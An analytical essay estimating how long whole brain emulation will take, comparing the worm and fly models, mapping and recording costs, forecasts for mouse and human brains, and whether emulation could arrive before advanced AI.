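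Eon's 2028 deadline looks out of reach even for mapping the wiring. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse's brain by that year. Schons's own optimistic estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain is about five years.

Eon could still claim success with almost any result, because the target doesn't define "emulate". Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could already run 70 million very simple simulated neurons with guessed wiring. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, has argued that uploading comes in "different levels", according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*.

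### The delay for each standard

| Standard | Worm (wiring diagram 1986) | Fly (whole-brain diagram 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | met after 39 years, by modWorm in 2025 | met in the same year, by Shiu's model |
| Network | not met after 40 years; Creamer's model comes closest, but covers only the head of immobilised worms | not met after 2 years; the visual model comes closest, but covers only the motion pathways |
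| Animal | not met after 40 years | not met after 2 years |

The gap in the first row depends partly on the choice of starting date. Tracing the fly's wiring took about five years, and fly biologists had studied its feeding circuits long before the map was finished. modWorm is simple enough that somebody could probably have built something like it well before 2025, so the worm's 39-year delay reflects how little attention the problem got at least as much as how hard it was.

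Eon's fly doesn't change the last row. Preserving Hope points out that because the fly has ready-made movement controllers, a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

The lower two rows contain only unfinished waits, so nobody can calculate an average delay from them. A crude rule for such cases is to assume that the wait is about half over, which gives another 40 years for the worm and another two for the fly. These estimates can't both be right unless the fly is 20 times easier to simulate, and the comparison of the two animals gives no reason to think so. The estimates mostly reflect when each diagram came out.

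### Calendar years and years of work

Forty years is also the wrong number to carry over to a well-funded project, because few people were working for most of that time. A simple formula helps here:

$$T = S + \frac{P}{n}$$

$T$ is the total time, $S$ is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, $P$ is the time that one team would need for the work that teams can share, and $n$ is the number of teams. Suppose, generously, that one team had worked on the worm for all 40 years. The record would then fit any of these made-up cases:

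| Steps in sequence ($S$) | Shareable work ($P$) | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 35 years | 40 years | 8.5 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 40 years | 22 years |
| 35 years | 5 years | 40 years | 35.5 years |

The worm's history doesn't show which row is right. Part of the delay came from waiting for tools from other fields, such as bright calcium indicators, and more money for worm simulation would not necessarily have produced them sooner. Those tools now exist, so that part of the delay shouldn't recur for the fly. A similar delay may well occur for the mouse, because nobody has a way to record all of its neurons.

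Some of the work can easily be done in parallel. The first complete fly map took about 33 person-years of corrections, according to Mineault, and many people made them at once. Other steps take a minimum amount of time. According to a 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and chemically preparing a human brain takes several weeks, regardless of how many microscopes are available.

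By the memo's estimate, spending specifically on brain emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would therefore be 10 to 50 times the annual total, but the memo argues that it probably would not buy a decade or more of progress, because such a small field would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories. A finished mouse map would also help only if it had captured the right molecules, which nobody can find out without first trying to model the neurons.

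### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a project on some small-brained animal needs 8 years for mapping, 10 for measuring what neurons do, and 4 for fitting and testing the model. These durations are invented but roughly plausible. According to Schons, the project to record and map a single zebrafish began in 2019, cost more than $10 million and went through hundreds of trial-and-error attempts. Its researchers expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026, seven years after the project began.

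If the three stages run in sequence, the project takes 8 + 10 + 4 = 22 years. If mapping and measurement overlap completely, the shorter one adds no time, and the project takes 10 + 4 = 14 years.

| Change to the plan | In sequence | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 years | 14 years |
| Mapping takes 4 years instead of 8 | 18 years | 14 years |
| Measurement takes 5 years instead of 10 | 17 years | 12 years |
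| Both | 13 years | 9 years |
| Testing fails once, which adds 5 years of measurement and 4 of fitting | 31 years | 23 years |

Halving the mapping time does not shorten the project if mapping overlaps with a longer stage. Recent progress has been fastest in mapping, with no comparable advance in measurement. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, mainly because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

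A project can overlap the stages only by working on many animals at once, because researchers must record from an animal's neurons before they preserve its brain. The project may then map dozens of brains before learning that the maps lack something the model needs.

The last row is the most likely complication. Researchers found most of the faults in the fly models, such as the missing gap junctions and the runaway smell circuit, only when they ran the models and compared them with living flies, so a schedule without time for a second round is probably too short.

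### How the number of pairs grows

A network of $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. The order matters because neuron A's effect on B can differ from B's effect on A.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 90,902 |
| Fly, 2024 brain map | 139,255 | about 19 billion |
| Mouse brain | about 70 million | about 5 million billion |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 7 × 10²¹ |

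The worm's signal atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of the total. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm but 213,000 times as many pairs, so an atlas covering a quarter of them would include about 5 billion.

Testing every pair takes fewer stimulations than there are pairs, because each stimulation tests as many pairs as there are neurons being recorded. If researchers could record every neuron, the number of stimulations would grow in proportion to $n$. If they can record only a fraction $c$ at a time, they have to repeat the series about $1/c$ times. For a mouse, a single series at the atlas's rate takes about 66 years. With one million of the 70 million neurons in view, the researchers would need 70 series, or roughly 4,700 years of microscope time. They could divide that among many microscopes and mice, but would then be combining values from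 different animals.

Grouping neurons into cell types greatly reduces the number of pairs to study. The male fly's 11,691 types form about 137 million ordered pairs, around 0.5% of the number of neuron pairs in that map. But pairs alone don't show how a neuron combines its inputs.

Recording capacity is still far below what it would take to follow every neuron in a mouse or human brain. In the 1980s, by Schons's account, electrodes could follow about five cells at 200 readings a second each, or 1,000 readings a second in total. Microscopes now follow a million cells at about 20 readings a second each, or 20 million in total. Following every neuron in a mouse's brain at 200 readings a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times the current capacity. A human brain would take 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times the current capacity.

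*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) estimates that data acquisition has grown about fivefold a decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 years for the mouse and 85 for a human. Schons's figures for the 1980s and today imply growth of about twelvefold a decade, which would shorten these times to about 26 and 55 years. All of these estimates may be too short, because light doesn't reach most of a mammal's brain.

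Schons doesn't expect anyone to record the activity of a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the near term. He hopes researchers will learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which they can study in dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". His estimated dates for emulating mouse and human brains depend heavily on it.

### Current projections

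| Brain | Projected date | Projected cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one million neurons | plausibly "within the decade" | low hundreds of millions of dollars | *State of Brain Emulation 2025* |
| Fly or larval zebrafish | three to eight years, so about 2029 to 2034 | about $100 million | Schons |
| Mouse | 2030s, possibly ten years later | about $1 billion, possibly ten times more | Schons |
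| Human | late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later | tens of billions of dollars | Schons |

An article from the Allen Institute in May 2026 gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and puts a human emulation "a few decades away". This isn't independent confirmation, because the 2025 report, led by Schons, was co-written by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Eon's Philip Shiu, among others. The dates rest on conversations with experts and guesses from technological trends. In an older, separate estimate, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, put the median year for the necessary technology at 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

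Schons calls his figures optimistic, and his margins of error allow only for later dates and higher costs. His estimate of the late 2040s for a human brain is therefore closer to the early end of his range than the middle, and the range ends in the 2090s. His dates for the mouse and human brains also assume that the small-brain project succeeds first.

The estimates of mapping cost have the firmest basis. The cost fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm in the 1980s to about $100 for recent small-animal projects. Mapping a brain for a billion dollars would require about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Proofreading a mouse neuron costs around $1,000, so that cost would have to fall about a hundredfold. PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would provide most of that drop if it holds up at the scale of a mouse brain.

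It is less clear what the money would buy. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals and to lack any particular individual's memories. He lists plasticity among the necessary components, but the memo interprets the date for a human emulation as referring to a brain with frozen connections, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn.

For the fly, three to eight years is believable for meeting the network standard if somebody funds the whole project soon. It is hard to believe for the animal standard, because nobody has yet measured how synapses across a fly's brain change as it learns, and the visual and feeding models both got their results by leaving learning out. The Preserving Hope post expects years of further recordings and model-building before anyone uploads a fly, and mentions a cost of billions of dollars, at least ten times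 Schons's figure.

### Emulation and the arrival of advanced AI

Some people hope that emulated humans could help make advanced AI safe, for example by letting trusted people work as digital copies. The memo forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Expert estimates for a human emulation start in the mid-2040s, so there is "essentially no overlap" between the two timelines. The AGI forecast is one person's, but the conclusion would hold even if AGI arrived several years later than forecast.

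The obvious reply is that AI could speed up the work. The memo's author accepts much of this and assumes that a superintelligent AI would trace neurons almost for free and design far better experiments. The remaining steps involve living or preserved tissue and mostly have to follow one another:

| Step after AGI | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | each batch of cultured neurons has to mature, and the work takes two to four batches |
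| Scan, emulate and check at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months | every error means another round |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | tissue preparation and imaging |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic total, at a cost of around $10 billion, and more than a year as realistic.

In the memo's schedule, human emulation comes after AGI, but it could still arrive in the 2030s or early 2040s if AGI arrives in the 2030s. That is much earlier than Schons projects. He doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps limited by chemistry and physics, and he thinks the field relies on practical knowledge that people gain over years at the bench.

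The two disagree mainly about how long each round of testing takes and how many rounds there will be. The memo allows for one or two mouse rounds. The worm and fly models suggest there will be more, since each new test has tended to expose another missing value, though small groups did that work at a human pace. The rules of learning are the most likely source of extra rounds, because checking them means watching an emulation over days or longer. Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. The memo notes that common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and that changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be "effectively drunk or insane".

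The author also doubts that emulations would be much use. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. By the memo's central estimate, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same person. The main exception would be if AI development halted worldwide for long enough that emulation could catch up. The author puts the chance that such a halt is possible and that emulations would be useful during it at about 1%. The author also estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by less than two weeks. These figures are rough and were worked out with the help of an AI model.

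### Results that should change an estimate

| Result | Effect on an estimate |
|---|---|
| With one set of values per cell type, the zebrafish map predicts activity in a fish left out of the fitting | shorten; measurement would grow with the number of types, not neurons |
| A model predicts a neuron's responses from its shape and molecules alone | shorten most for mice and humans, whose brains nobody can record completely |
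| Proofreading a mouse neuron falls to a few dollars | shorten slightly, unless mapping is the slowest stage |
| Laboratories cut a full round of measuring, fitting and testing from years to months | shorten; each failed test would cost less |
| Predictions for the worm stop improving as recordings accumulate | lengthen for every animal |
| A faithful model needs hundreds of kinds of molecule, a possibility Schons raises | lengthen; researchers might have to repeat maps that lack them |
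| Synapses change differently in a living brain and in a dish | lengthen for the animal standard, and for the memo's schedule after AGI |

Bigger simulations should have almost no effect on how long brain emulation takes. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating about five minutes of activity took some ten hours. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, a scan far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation supplied none of the measurements that worm and fly modellers lack.

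Schons's forecast for small brains can be tested by 2034, provided researchers agree before then on what counts as success. If by 2034 no fly or zebrafish model can predict activity and perturbation responses across the brain in animals whose data were not used to fit it, his dates for the mouse and the human should be pushed back by at least as long as the small-brain model is overdue. If a model does this by 2029, the 40-year delay for the worm will have been a poor guide to how long other brains will take.
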